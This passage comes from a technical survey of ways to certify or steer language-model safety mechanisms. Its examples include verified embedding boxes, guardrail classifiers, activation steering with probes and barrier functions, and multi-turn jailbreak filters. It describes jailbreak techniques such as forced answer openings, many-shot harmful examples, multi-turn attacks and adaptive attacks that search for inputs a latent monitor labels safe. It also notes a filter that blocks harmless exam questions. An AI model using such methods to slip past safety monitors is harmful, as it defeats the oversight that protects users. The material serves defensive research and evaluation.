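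A smaller box avoids the problem. If both coordinates run from 0.5 to 0.87, the lowest sum in the box is 1 and the verification succeeds. But this box contains only the middle third of the quarter circle, and the certificate would be just as valid if the classifier missed every prompt on the other two thirds. Five boxes of suitable sizes can cover the whole quarter circle and all pass, but in thousands of dimensions the number of boxes needed can become unmanageable.

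As in bound propagation, points that no input maps to can make verification fail, but they cannot lead it to prove something false. Inputs outside the region never cause a failure, so a designer can get a perfect verification score by making the regions so small that they contain no new inputs.

A region can also contain representations of the wrong inputs. If a harmless prompt's representation lies in a box labelled "harmful", a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will flag that prompt.

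### Boxes built from reworded sentences

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. In the narrow sense, the gap is that most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, although every sentence has a vector, so nobody can translate a region back into a list of sentences. In the broader sense, it also includes an encoder's mistakes, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

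One study examines two chatbot filters. The first recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the second recognises medical questions. Each sentence becomes a vector of 30 numbers, which a small network classifies.

Each region is built from one training sentence and generated variations of it. Some variations contain typing errors ("Are you a ronot?"), some drop or reorder words, and some are rephrasings by a language model. The region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of the sentence and its variations. The space is first rotated so that the box lines up with the directions in which the vectors vary most, which leaves less empty space inside.

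Two measurements describe the result. Verifiability is the share of boxes in which a verifier can prove that the network classifies every point correctly. Generalisability is the share of a large collection of reworded sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one box. It is a measure of coverage, and it can be computed without the network. For an ordinarily trained network, the two pull in opposite directions:

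| Regions | Robot questions: boxes verified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: boxes verified | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube reaching 0.005 to each side of every sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube reaching 0.05 to each side of every sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One box around the whole class, shrunk to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
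| Box around each sentence and its variations | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes nearly always pass, but the medical ones contain only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Boxes built from variations pass more often than the 0.05 cubes and contain more rewordings. For the robot questions, the boxes and the 0.05 cubes have about the same volume, so the boxes do better there because of their shape, which follows the directions in which rewording moves a vector.

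The table counts rewordings inside any box, including boxes that failed verification. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the boxes that passed. They trained the network on the worst points they could find in each box and discarded variations whose vectors pointed too far from the original's. They also used a verifier that can always determine whether a box passes, given enough time. With their best network, the verified boxes contained 21.65% of the rewordings of robot questions and 70.6% of the rewordings of medical questions. The certificate gives no information about rewordings outside those boxes.

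Even these figures may be too high for questions that users phrase independently, because the rewordings in the test come from the same training sentences and generators as the rewordings that define the boxes. The figures almost equal the shares of boxes that passed, 21.89% and 73.47%, as expected if each verified box mainly contains variations of its own sentence.

Casadio and colleagues measured precision by looking for sentences of the wrong class inside the boxes. At most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions (0.09%) contained one, and none of the medical boxes did. One of the wrong-class sentences was a rewording of "Are you a chump?", which is not a question about being a machine.

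This test covers only rewordings of sentences that already carry the wrong label. It cannot detect a variation that changes the original sentence's meaning and enlarges the box. Such variations are common. One language model turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" When two people checked a sample of robot questions that the same model had rephrased, they judged that only 78% and 70%, respectively, still deserved the original label.

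Casadio and colleagues built these steps into a tool called ANTONIO, which lets users swap the encoder, the kind of variation or the verifier. They propose placing a verified filter in front of a chatbot. The filter would send a question to a fixed, rule-based reply if the question falls in a verified box or the network flags it. Coverage is easy to check for each question, because the system has already computed the question's vector and only needs to compare it with the sides of the boxes. Questions outside the verified boxes have no guarantee and depend on the network's ordinary accuracy.

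### The worst corner of a guardrail classifier

Kezins and colleagues drew similar boxes in the last hidden layer of three guardrail classifiers they trained, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes from 10,000 prompts labelled as harmful in a public collection of toxic text.

To find the lowest score in a box, the verifier minimises the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ + b computed by the classifier's last step, its head. Each coordinate xᵢ appears in only one term and can vary within the box independently of the others, so the verifier can minimise each term separately. The term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at the lower end of the side, lᵢ, if wᵢ is positive and at the upper end, uᵢ, if wᵢ is negative, so the sum is lowest at a corner of the box.

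For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where the sum is 1 and the score is about 0.73. The box passes if the threshold for "harmful" is 0.48 and fails if it is 0.80. Rotating the box beforehand does not change the result, because applying the same rotation to the weights leaves every score the same.

The calculation is exact for the box, but the worst corner combines the least favourable values of all 4,096 coordinates in Llama's vectors, which a real prompt is unlikely to do. A failure at that corner could therefore be a false alarm, like the one in the quarter circle example.

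Every configuration of boxes failed for all three classifiers, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or a separate box for each cluster of prompts. They could not turn the failing points back into text. Instead they ran the classifiers on the prompts that define the boxes and found real misses among them:

| Classifier | AUC | Harmful test prompts flagged | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 prompts | Fitted distribution above the threshold |
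|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9560 | 86% | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.8229 | 85% | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9937 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The test set for the second and third columns contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

The lowest scores show that the failures are not all false alarms. They also explain why the single box failed. A box contains every example used to build it, so one misclassified example is enough to make it fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the failure without any proof. With several boxes, a misclassified prompt may not make any box fail, because the clustering method can leave unusual prompts out of every cluster. A designer could remove the misclassified prompts and try again,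 but the certificate would then cover only prompts resembling those the classifier already catches.

The single box for Llama also had poor coverage. It was built from 9,900 harmful prompts but contained only 23% of the 100 held-out ones, although the classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Using several boxes raised the share to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that, in the larger model, harmful prompts spread over a wide area that no box encloses well.

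The number of coordinates explains much of this loss. A new prompt falls outside the box if it sets a new minimum or maximum in any coordinate. The chance of that is 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. If the coordinates varied independently, a prompt would stay within range in all 4,096 with probability (1 − 2/9,901)⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 44%. For the 768 coordinates of the standard GPT-2, the same formula gives 86%, and the actual GPT-2 box contained 83% of held-out harmful prompts. However, that box had a precision of only 56%, so it also contained many harmless prompts. GPT-2 would have had to flag those too for the box to be verified.

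The probabilistic certificates in the table's last column do not follow the test results. GPT-2 has the weakest AUC but the highest percentage, while Llama flagged every harmful test prompt but reaches only 80%. The remaining 20% may include both real prompts that Llama would miss and regions where the fitted distribution puts probability but no prompt falls, and the percentage alone does not show how much of it is due to each. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues also had to ignore correlations between coordinates because they had too few examples to estimate them.

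The result also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.48 to 0.13 raises BERT's figure from 55% to 100%, but cuts its test accuracy from 90% to 70.5% because BERT then flags many more harmless prompts.

The proof covers only the head, so it does not limit how far a small change of wording can move the last hidden vector. Even a box that passed verification would guarantee only that the head flags every vector inside it.

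### Steered vectors that no prompt produces

Proofs about whole regions of activation space cover vectors that no text can produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that if a researcher adds a steering vector to a model's activations, then with probability 1 no prompt produces exactly the same activations without steering.

The proof treats the squared distance g between the activations of a steered prompt s and an unsteered prompt s′ as a function of the model's parameters. It assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, which make g real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct parameters for which g is not zero, so a random draw of parameters makes g zero with probability 0. There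 are countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair has identical activations is also 0.

Trained models do not have random parameters, but their training starts from random ones, and the proof relies on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that a finite number of gradient steps preserves this kind of property. The proof covers random steering vectors and also the most common kind in practice, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a steering vector to force a match at one token position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

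Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. At each position, they tried every vocabulary token and compared the resulting activation with the target. This search recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. Choosing the token with the nearest activation at each position mostly reproduced the original prompt, which gave the unsteered answer.

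For certificates, this means that a failing point in activation space, such as the corner of a box, does not prove that any prompt causes the failure. But the theorem does not show that such a point is harmless, because it rules out only exact matches. Prompts form a countable set in a continuous space, so almost every vector lacks an exact prompt, including vectors a billionth of a unit from one that a prompt produces. If a linear head with weights w gives a failing point a sum that is 0.3 below the threshold, it also misses every prompt whose vector lies within 0.3/‖w‖ of that point. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

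The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, so its proof does not cover the rounding that computers do. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 2,000-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share the same vector at a given position. In a test with numbers rounded to 4 bits, steered activations still had no matching prompt.

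A certificate that holds for a whole region remains valid even if prompts can't reach every point in it. Covering the unreachable points can even be useful, because anyone who can download a model's weights can edit its activations, and the proof still applies if the edited vectors are in the region. Shrinking the region to what prompts can reach makes the proof easier, but it then no longer protects against that attacker.

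Certifying a region that covers the steered vectors does not rule out the behaviour they cause, because prompts can produce similar behaviour through other activations. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a harmful request. As more examples made the model more likely to comply, its activations moved further from the steered ones. In a second experiment, they forced models to begin the answer with the word "Here". This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not refuse from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. A version of the model trained to withstand changes to its activations completely resisted the forced opening, but steering still succeeded in 91.0% of cases. A certificate therefore needs to state whether it covers prompts, edited activations or both.

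### Certifying what a generator can produce

If a box contains too many points that no input produces, a designer can replace the box with the set of outputs of a generative model. For the quarter circle, the generator could turn each angle c between 0° and 90° into the point (cos c, sin c). A verifier then has to prove that cos c + sin c exceeds 0.9 for every such angle, which is true. The corner (0, 0) no longer causes a false alarm because the generator never outputs it.

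Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, apply this idea to photographs of faces. They encode a picture and its mirror image, then draw a line segment between the two codes. A decoder turns the points on the segment into pictures of the head at intermediate angles, and the verifier checks that a baldness classifier gives the same output for all of them. A box around the two pictures in pixel space, or any other convex region containing both, would not work because it would also contain the straight line between them, including their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless blend of two faces.

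The method follows the segment through the decoder and then the classifier. The segment bends wherever a unit switches on or off, and the method cuts it there to keep each piece straight. Because the number of pieces can grow very quickly, the method encloses groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, which makes the proof less precise but keeps it sound.

The method can also give a lower bound on the probability that the property holds at a random point on the segment. Each piece or box has a weight equal to its share of the original segment, and the bound is the total weight of those that pass completely. In a small example by Mirman and colleagues, a box with weight 0.6 passes and the remaining piece, with weight 0.4, contains a failing point, so the property holds for at least 60% of the segment.

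A proof made through a generator covers only the variation that the generator can express. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) states as a lemma that certification through a generator is sound if and only if both the verifier and the chosen set of codes are sound. The codes must account for every variation in question, and if they leave one out, the certification is unsound even with a perfect verifier.

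Coverage is harder to determine for robots and vehicles, because a camera's surroundings keep changing. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may meet, and presents generators as a current substitute. Katz, Corso and colleagues took this approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway in a flight simulator. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error from a wing camera's image, reduced to 128 pixels. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

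A trained generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, its true heading error and two extra numbers that stand for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs instead of 128. The verifier divides the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells, bounds the steering angle in each cell, and works out every cell the aircraft could enter next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it provably stays on the runway. If that error is below 10 degrees, it also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. These guarantees hold provided the generator can produce every image the camera captures.

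To check that proviso, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest generated image to each of their 10,000 training images and measured the distance. They found that one of their generators had learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would not have covered views with a dash, so they used a better generator. Extreme values of the two extra numbers also often gave images with visible flaws, so they limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1. This removed a source of false alarms and barely changed the distances to the training images.

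An exact match is unlikely even with a good generator, so the guarantee may cover few or none of the images that a camera records. If the steering bounds also held within a robustness radius r of every generated image, they would cover all real images within r of the generator's range. Katz and colleagues propose combining generated variation with noise as future work.

A radius helps only with images that resemble the training data. All 10,000 images come from one 200-metre stretch of the simulated runway, and the distance measurement uses the images the generator was trained on. The measurement can reveal views in that data that the generator failed to learn, but not views missing from the data, such as the runway in other weather or at another time of day.

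## Steering that guarantees what a probe reads, and the text that results

A designer can force activations into a certified region instead of estimating which inputs the region covers. Steering methods check each activation while the model generates text and push it toward the region if it lies outside. If the push is proven to bring every such activation inside, this solves the coverage problem. But the region's "safe" label usually comes from a probe, and the resulting text may still be unsafe.

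### The shortest push that satisfies a probe

In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) attach a linear probe for toxicity to every layer of a language model. Their method, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), intervenes whenever a probe's toxicity reading exceeds a chosen limit p.

The probe computes one score for "non-toxic", W₁ · x, and one for "toxic", W₂ · x, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Writing w for the difference W₁ − W₂, this gives

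toxic probability = 1 / (1 + exp(w · x))

The probability is at most p exactly when

w · x ≥ ln(1/p − 1)

The activations that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest route to that boundary runs along w. Adding c times w to the activation raises w · x by c‖w‖². The smallest sufficient push is therefore

θ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w · x) / ‖w‖² × w

if the reading is above p, and zero otherwise.

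For p = 0.1, the boundary is at w · x = ln 9, or about 2.2. Suppose w = (3, 4) and x = (1, −1). Then w · x is −1, and the probe reads a toxic probability of 73%. The push has to raise w · x by 3.2, and ‖w‖² is 25, so θ is 0.128 × (3, 4), or about (0.38, 0.51). The new activation is (1.38, −0.49), and the probe now reads 10%. The push has a length of 0.64, and with p = 0.01 it would be 1.12.

Cheng and colleagues started from a harder problem. They wanted the pushes θ₁ to θ_T for all T layers that keep every probe at or below p with the smallest total of squared lengths, subject to

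xₜ₊₁ = layerₜ(xₜ + θₜ)

This constraint describes how steering at one layer changes the activation at the next. Transformer layers are too irregular for an exact solution, so Cheng and colleagues drop the constraint and solve for each layer separately.

The probe guarantee still holds under this simplification, because LiSeCo computes each push from the activation that reaches the layer, which already includes the effects of earlier pushes. But the sum of the squared push lengths can be larger than necessary. Suppose the reading w · x is acceptable at layer 1 but will be too low by 1 at layer 2. Suppose also that w has length 1 at both layers, and that the layer between them triples any change along w. LiSeCo makes no push at layer 1 and a push of length 1 at layer 2. A method that accounted for the tripling would push by 0.3 at layer 1 and 0.1 at layer 2, which reduces the sum of squares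 from 1 to 0.1.

Neither version of the problem constrains the text. The theorem covers only the probes' readings, so it would hold even if the probes had learned something other than toxicity.

### Probe scores and toxic text

Cheng and colleagues trained the probes on 30,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. On held-out comments, the probes were right 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then had three models continue prompts from a different collection, generating up to 50 new tokens per prompt. A separate classifier, trained on Twitter posts, labelled the resulting text as toxic or non-toxic.

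The main comparison used prompts that had drawn a toxic continuation from the unsteered model: 25 for Llama-3-8B, 37 for Mistral-7B and 37 for Pythia-6.9B. Steering kept the probe scores below p, consistent with the theorem. If the probes measured toxicity correctly, the share of toxic continuations should also have stayed below p, but it did so only for Mistral.

The rank correlation between the probe score and the external classifier's score followed the same order, at 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, where it was not statistically significant. The probes' accuracy on the training collection of comments was similar for all three models and highest for Pythia, at 89.6%, so it did not predict which model's text the probes could control.

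The test is small, since one toxic text out of 25 is 4%. It is also demanding, because a probe whose probabilities are right on average over all texts can still be wrong on a subset chosen for its toxicity. The external classifier also makes mistakes. Despite these limitations of the test, the guarantee still covers only the probe's output, not the text.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to probes that learned toxicity only approximately and do not generalise well beyond their training data. Steering can also make an accurate probe less reliable. The push changes the activation only along w, but later layers may rely on a different direction. If that direction is at 60 degrees to w, the push of 0.64 in the example moves the activation only 0.32 along it. At 90 degrees, the push does not move the activation along that direction at all, but the probe's reading still falls to 10%.

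Models that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions were the best at combining low toxicity with natural text, even though their probe scores fell less than those of the steered models. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the fine-tuned models had their own probes. A low probe score was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for harmless text.

Lowering p in LiSeCo reduced the share of toxic continuations, and at p = 0.01 LiSeCo matched instruction tuning for Llama. An operator can therefore reduce toxicity by lowering p, but has to measure how each setting affects the text. LiSeCo increased the time per token by 8% to 17%.

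### Several boundaries at once

Harmful content comes in many kinds, so one flat boundary may be too simple for it. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn several linear constraints in the representation space. Together the constraints enclose a flat-sided region, which the paper calls the safety polytope (SaP).

There is no simple formula like LiSeCo's for moving an activation into such a region. In the implementation that *BarrierSteer* uses for comparison, SaP has 30 constraints and searches for a better activation in 100 small steps, balancing the distance moved against penalties for violated constraints. Because violations are penalized rather than ruled out, the search can stop outside the polytope. The search also took 191 milliseconds per token on a small model.

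*BarrierSteer* replaces the flat boundaries with curved ones. It trains neural networks b₁ to b_K, each of which maps a hidden state h from one layer to a single number. Training pushes all K numbers to zero or above for safe states and at least one below zero for unsafe states. The safe set is all states where every bₖ(h) is non-negative.

The labels come from whole responses. For the main experiment, the models answered attacks based on 320 harmful requests, and a classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Every token's hidden state got the label of the complete answer. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model, but a harmless opening sentence is labelled unsafe if the answer later turns harmful.

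During generation, the method treats the change from one token's hidden state to the next as a velocity. The model's own velocity is hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If the new state violates a constraint, the method looks for the closest velocity u that meets the barrier condition. In the first version of the paper, this is the quadratic program

minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖²

subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ₋₁) · u + α bₖ(hₜ₋₁) ≥ 0 for every k

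The gradient ∇bₖ points in the direction in which bₖ rises fastest, so ∇bₖ · u is the rate at which bₖ changes. The constraint is the barrier function's usual limit on how fast the safety score may fall. The method then replaces the hidden state with hₜ₋₁ + u.

This one-step model of motion does not include attention or later layers. It is still correct for the overwritten vector, because the method puts that vector exactly where the model predicts. It does not describe how the rest of the network responds.

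The first version of *BarrierSteer* states a theorem that a hidden state that starts in the safe set always stays there, and that a state outside the set approaches it exponentially. In the theorem, the paper equates this with "safety guarantees for LLM", and in the introduction it promises "provable guarantees on safe behavior". In its abstract, the ICLR 2026 version also calls for mechanisms "supported by rigorous theoretical guarantees".

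The ICML 2026 abstract of *BarrierSteer* is more careful than the first version, describing the guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". The revised theorem covers a single local update and assumes that the one-step model is a good approximation. The first version included the caveat in its limitations that the guarantees concern hidden representations and not the meaning of the text, and the revision moves that condition into the main claim.

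### A safe rate and an unsafe step

The revised paper also states that the hidden state may be outside the safe set after a steering step. This is partly because the barrier condition limits a rate of change, while a language model's hidden state changes in discrete steps, one per token.

Let h be a single number and b(h) = 1 − h², so the safe set runs from −1 to 1. At h = 0.5, b is 0.75 and its slope is −1. With α = 1, the condition is

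−u + 0.75 ≥ 0

so any u up to 0.75 is allowed. In continuous time this is safe, because the limit on u tightens as h moves. But a full step of 0.75 lands at h = 1.25, where b is −0.56. The revised proof concludes that b should still be at least 0.75 × e⁻¹, or 0.28. That conclusion requires the condition to hold all the way along the step, and the method checks it only once.

The paper's default α is 0.01, which makes this failure much less likely. At h = 0.5, the largest permitted step is 0.0075, which is harmless. Where b is nearly flat, however, the same α permits large steps. At h = 0.001 the slope is −0.002, so the condition allows a step of 5, far outside the safe set. The method would take such a step if the model's own motion produced it.

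A small α also weakens the guarantee for states that are already unsafe. The theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α). With α = 0.01, that is a reduction of about 1% per step, so the violation can take up to about 69 steps to halve.

Flat boundaries avoid the problem with whole steps. If b is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the prediction b(h) + ∇b · u is exact for a step of any size. A step that starts in the safe set and meets the condition with α at most 1 therefore ends in the safe set. *BarrierSteer* compares linear and curved barriers, using separate barriers for 14 kinds of harm. The quadratic program left 8.87% of responses harmful with linear barriers and 1.82% with curved ones, even though curved barriers give a weaker guarantee.

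A faster variant merges all barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so if B is non-negative, every constraint holds. But B can be smaller than the smallest bₖ by as much as ln K / κ. In the main experiment, with four barriers and κ = 100, the difference is at most 0.014. For the 14 kinds of harm, the paper uses κ = 0.01, and the difference can reach 264. B can then be non-negative only if the 14 barriers average at least 264, but training only requires safe states to score zero or more. Unless the barriers produce values that large, the theorem's safe set is empty. This setting still reduced harmful responses from 22.77% to 0.86%, which the proof does not explain. With κ = 50, B approximates the smallest bₖ much more closely, but 7.59% of responses were still harmful.

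### Results under attack

The main experiment used 80 harmful requests that the barriers had not seen in training. Nine attack methods disguised the requests to get past the model's refusals. The table gives the first version's results, along with scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With SaP | With BarrierSteer | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, BarrierSteer |
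|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 9.72% | 0.00% | 74.22 | 73.62 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 1.09% | 64.22 | 64.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 0.42% | 20.92 | 17.29 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.70% | 24.94 | 9.73 |

These were standard attacks that did not take the defence into account. The later version adds adaptive attacks, which search for a successful prompt while the steering is active. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate was 0% for standard attacks and 53% for adaptive ones. Steering still lowered the adaptive success rate on all four models, but the near-zero rates in the table do not hold against adaptive attacks. Anyone who can optimise against a latent monitor can search for inputs that it labels safe but that still lead to harmful text.

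On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, steering also roughly halved the score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical ability, from 24.94 to 12.95 in the later version. Simpler steering methods and SaP lowered it to between 12.4 and 13.1 in the first version's tests, so most of this loss is not specific to barriers. Stronger steering, with α raised from 0.01 to 1, reduced successful attacks from 5.05% to zero but also lowered the GSM8K score from 12.43 to 7.99.

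*BarrierSteer* nevertheless argues for a conditional guarantee. A worst-case guarantee would need a barrier that matches the safety of the text for every possible prompt and response, which no finite set of examples can provide. An approximate safe set can still be useful, and the paper cites hidden-state classifiers that already work in production safety systems for frontier models. The defence also generalised to requests outside the training set, and developers can add a barrier for a newly discovered harm without retraining the model.

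A comparison on Gemma-2-9B suggests that the barrier calculation itself contributes to the result. The researchers used the same barriers only to detect unsafe states, and then applied a fixed correction. Attacks succeeded 18.17% of the time when the correction added a fixed vector and 12.50% when it removed a fixed direction, compared with 0% when the barriers also determined the correction. This is good evidence that the control method is useful in practice against the attacks and requests tested, but the theorem does not extend that evidence to others.

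### Planning across layers

LiSeCo ignores how a push at one layer affects later layers, and *BarrierSteer* edits only a single layer. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) account for how changes at one layer affect later ones. They argue that correcting each layer separately, as LiSeCo does, can require large pushes that degrade the text.

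Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear map, which describes how a small change in the layer's input alters its output. They then use the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory, to plan all the pushes together, minimising a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared push lengths. Computing the linear maps for every new prompt would be slow, but they found that the maps for a given layer are similar across prompts, so they compute the plan once and reuse it.

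The target is a setpoint. At layer k, the method takes the average activation on desirable prompts, subtracts the average on undesirable ones, and scales the difference to a vector vₖ of length 1. The feature strength of an activation z is vₖ · z, and the setpoint βₖ* is the desired value of that number. The push is

(βₖ* − vₖ · z) × Kₖvₖ

where the matrix Kₖ contains the regulator's plan. The further the activation is from the setpoint, the stronger the push.

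The theorem bounds the tracking error |vₖ · z − βₖ*|. Each layer adds some error because it is not exactly linear and because the reference activations do not exactly follow the network's dynamics. That error can grow or shrink as it passes through later layers, and the bound sums the resulting contributions. If the steered layers shrink deviations strongly enough, the bound falls from layer to layer.

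LiSeCo guarantees which side of the boundary the activation ends up on. A tracking bound guarantees this only if the setpoint is further inside the safe region than the largest possible error. The bound also depends on constants that measure how curved the layers are, which Skifstad and colleagues estimated from the largest values in sampled runs on Gemma-2-2B. The bound held at every layer in their ten test runs, but it is not proven, because values outside the sample could be larger.

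The effect on text was large. Each model continued 1,000 prompts in five separate trials, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. The comparison method pursues the same setpoints with a simpler feedback rule that has no model of the layers:

| Model | Toxic, no steering | Simpler feedback | Linear-quadratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
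| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Modelling the layers therefore helped, but less on the largest model in the table. On Gemma-2-2B, the text was also less natural. Its perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 8.95 to 12.26.

The effect of a setpoint on behaviour still has to be measured. In another experiment, Skifstad and colleagues steered models toward various topics after the opening "Once upon a time". Raising the setpoint changed how often the topic appeared, but the relationship differed between topics, so an operator cannot predict from accurate tracking alone how often a behaviour will occur. They also used the same controller to jailbreak models, making them comply with harmful requests, and the tracking bound applies equally well to the setpoint used for this.

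### A barrier for whole conversations

Some jailbreaks are spread over several turns. Each question looks harmless, but together they lead the model toward an answer it would have refused at the start. Hu, Robey and Liu therefore apply a barrier function to the whole conversation in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2026, first posted in 2025).

An embedding model turns each question and answer into a vector. A small network f keeps a running summary x of the conversation and updates it with each question u:

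xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

A second network, the safety predictor s, looks at the summary and the next question before the language model answers. It outputs the predicted probability of an unsafe answer minus that of the most likely safe rating, so negative values mean safe. The barrier function takes the worst case over all reasonable next questions:

φₖ(x) = max s(x, u) + η

where η is a safety margin. The theorem says that the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, φ is negative now and will still be negative after any reasonable next question.

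The theorem therefore covers future questions, which a check of the current question alone cannot do. But it requires f to describe how the conversation develops, s to predict unsafe answers correctly, and someone to specify the set of all reasonable questions. Hu and colleagues cannot compute that set, so for training they assume that the questions generated by three known attack methods are the worst possible ones. In use, the system checks only the question the user has just sent and blocks it if s + η is zero or more.

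Blocking has one advantage over steering: the language model never processes a blocked question, so its later layers cannot undo the intervention. For a question that passes, the system changes nothing, and safety depends entirely on the prediction. Hu and colleagues trained the networks on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and then used them to protect other models as well. With η = 0.001, the success rates of the three attacks changed as follows:

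| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |

If the theorem's conditions had held in these conversations, every attack success rate would have fallen to zero. Some attacks still succeeded, so the conditions did not hold, even for GPT-3.5-turbo and the attack methods that supplied the training data. The defence is still useful, and it generalises to some extent. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack out of the training data, the filter still reduced that attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5%.

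Even a small margin η can make the filter block harmless questions, because the predictor scores them close to harmful ones. In one example, an attacker leads a model from heist films to a plan for a robbery. The predictor gave −0.0010 to a question about how characters in such films typically plan their heists and 0.0002 to the final request for a plan. A margin of 0.001 is enough to bring the question about films to the blocking threshold. On Llama-3-8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 reduced the success rate of ActorAttack from 12% to 4%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64.5% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked many ordinary exam questions.

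## Erased information that later computation can recover

Steering controls the output of one particular probe. Concept erasure edits representations so that no probe of a given kind can recover a concept from them. This is meant to prevent later computation from using the concept too, but whether it does depends on which probes the guarantee covers.

### Equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced the best-known eraser, least-squares concept erasure, in *LEACE* (2023). It guarantees linear guardedness, which they define to mean that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

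Belrose and colleagues prove that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for every value of the concept. A linear predictor's average output over a group of examples that share a concept value equals its output at the group's average vector. When the average vectors are equal, this output is the same for every group. With a convex loss, replacing a group's outputs with their average never increases the loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear predictor.

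LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change among affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] × d

Here μ is the overall average, d is the difference between the two group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in x vary together. The fraction estimates how much of d is present in x, and the formula subtracts that amount.

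Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, s + c and s. The concept determines whether c is 1 or −1, and the two are equally likely. s is unrelated information with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting the first number to zero would erase the concept, but also one copy of s. LEACE uses the second number to work out c and subtracts only c from the first, which leaves (s, s). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the first number to zero.

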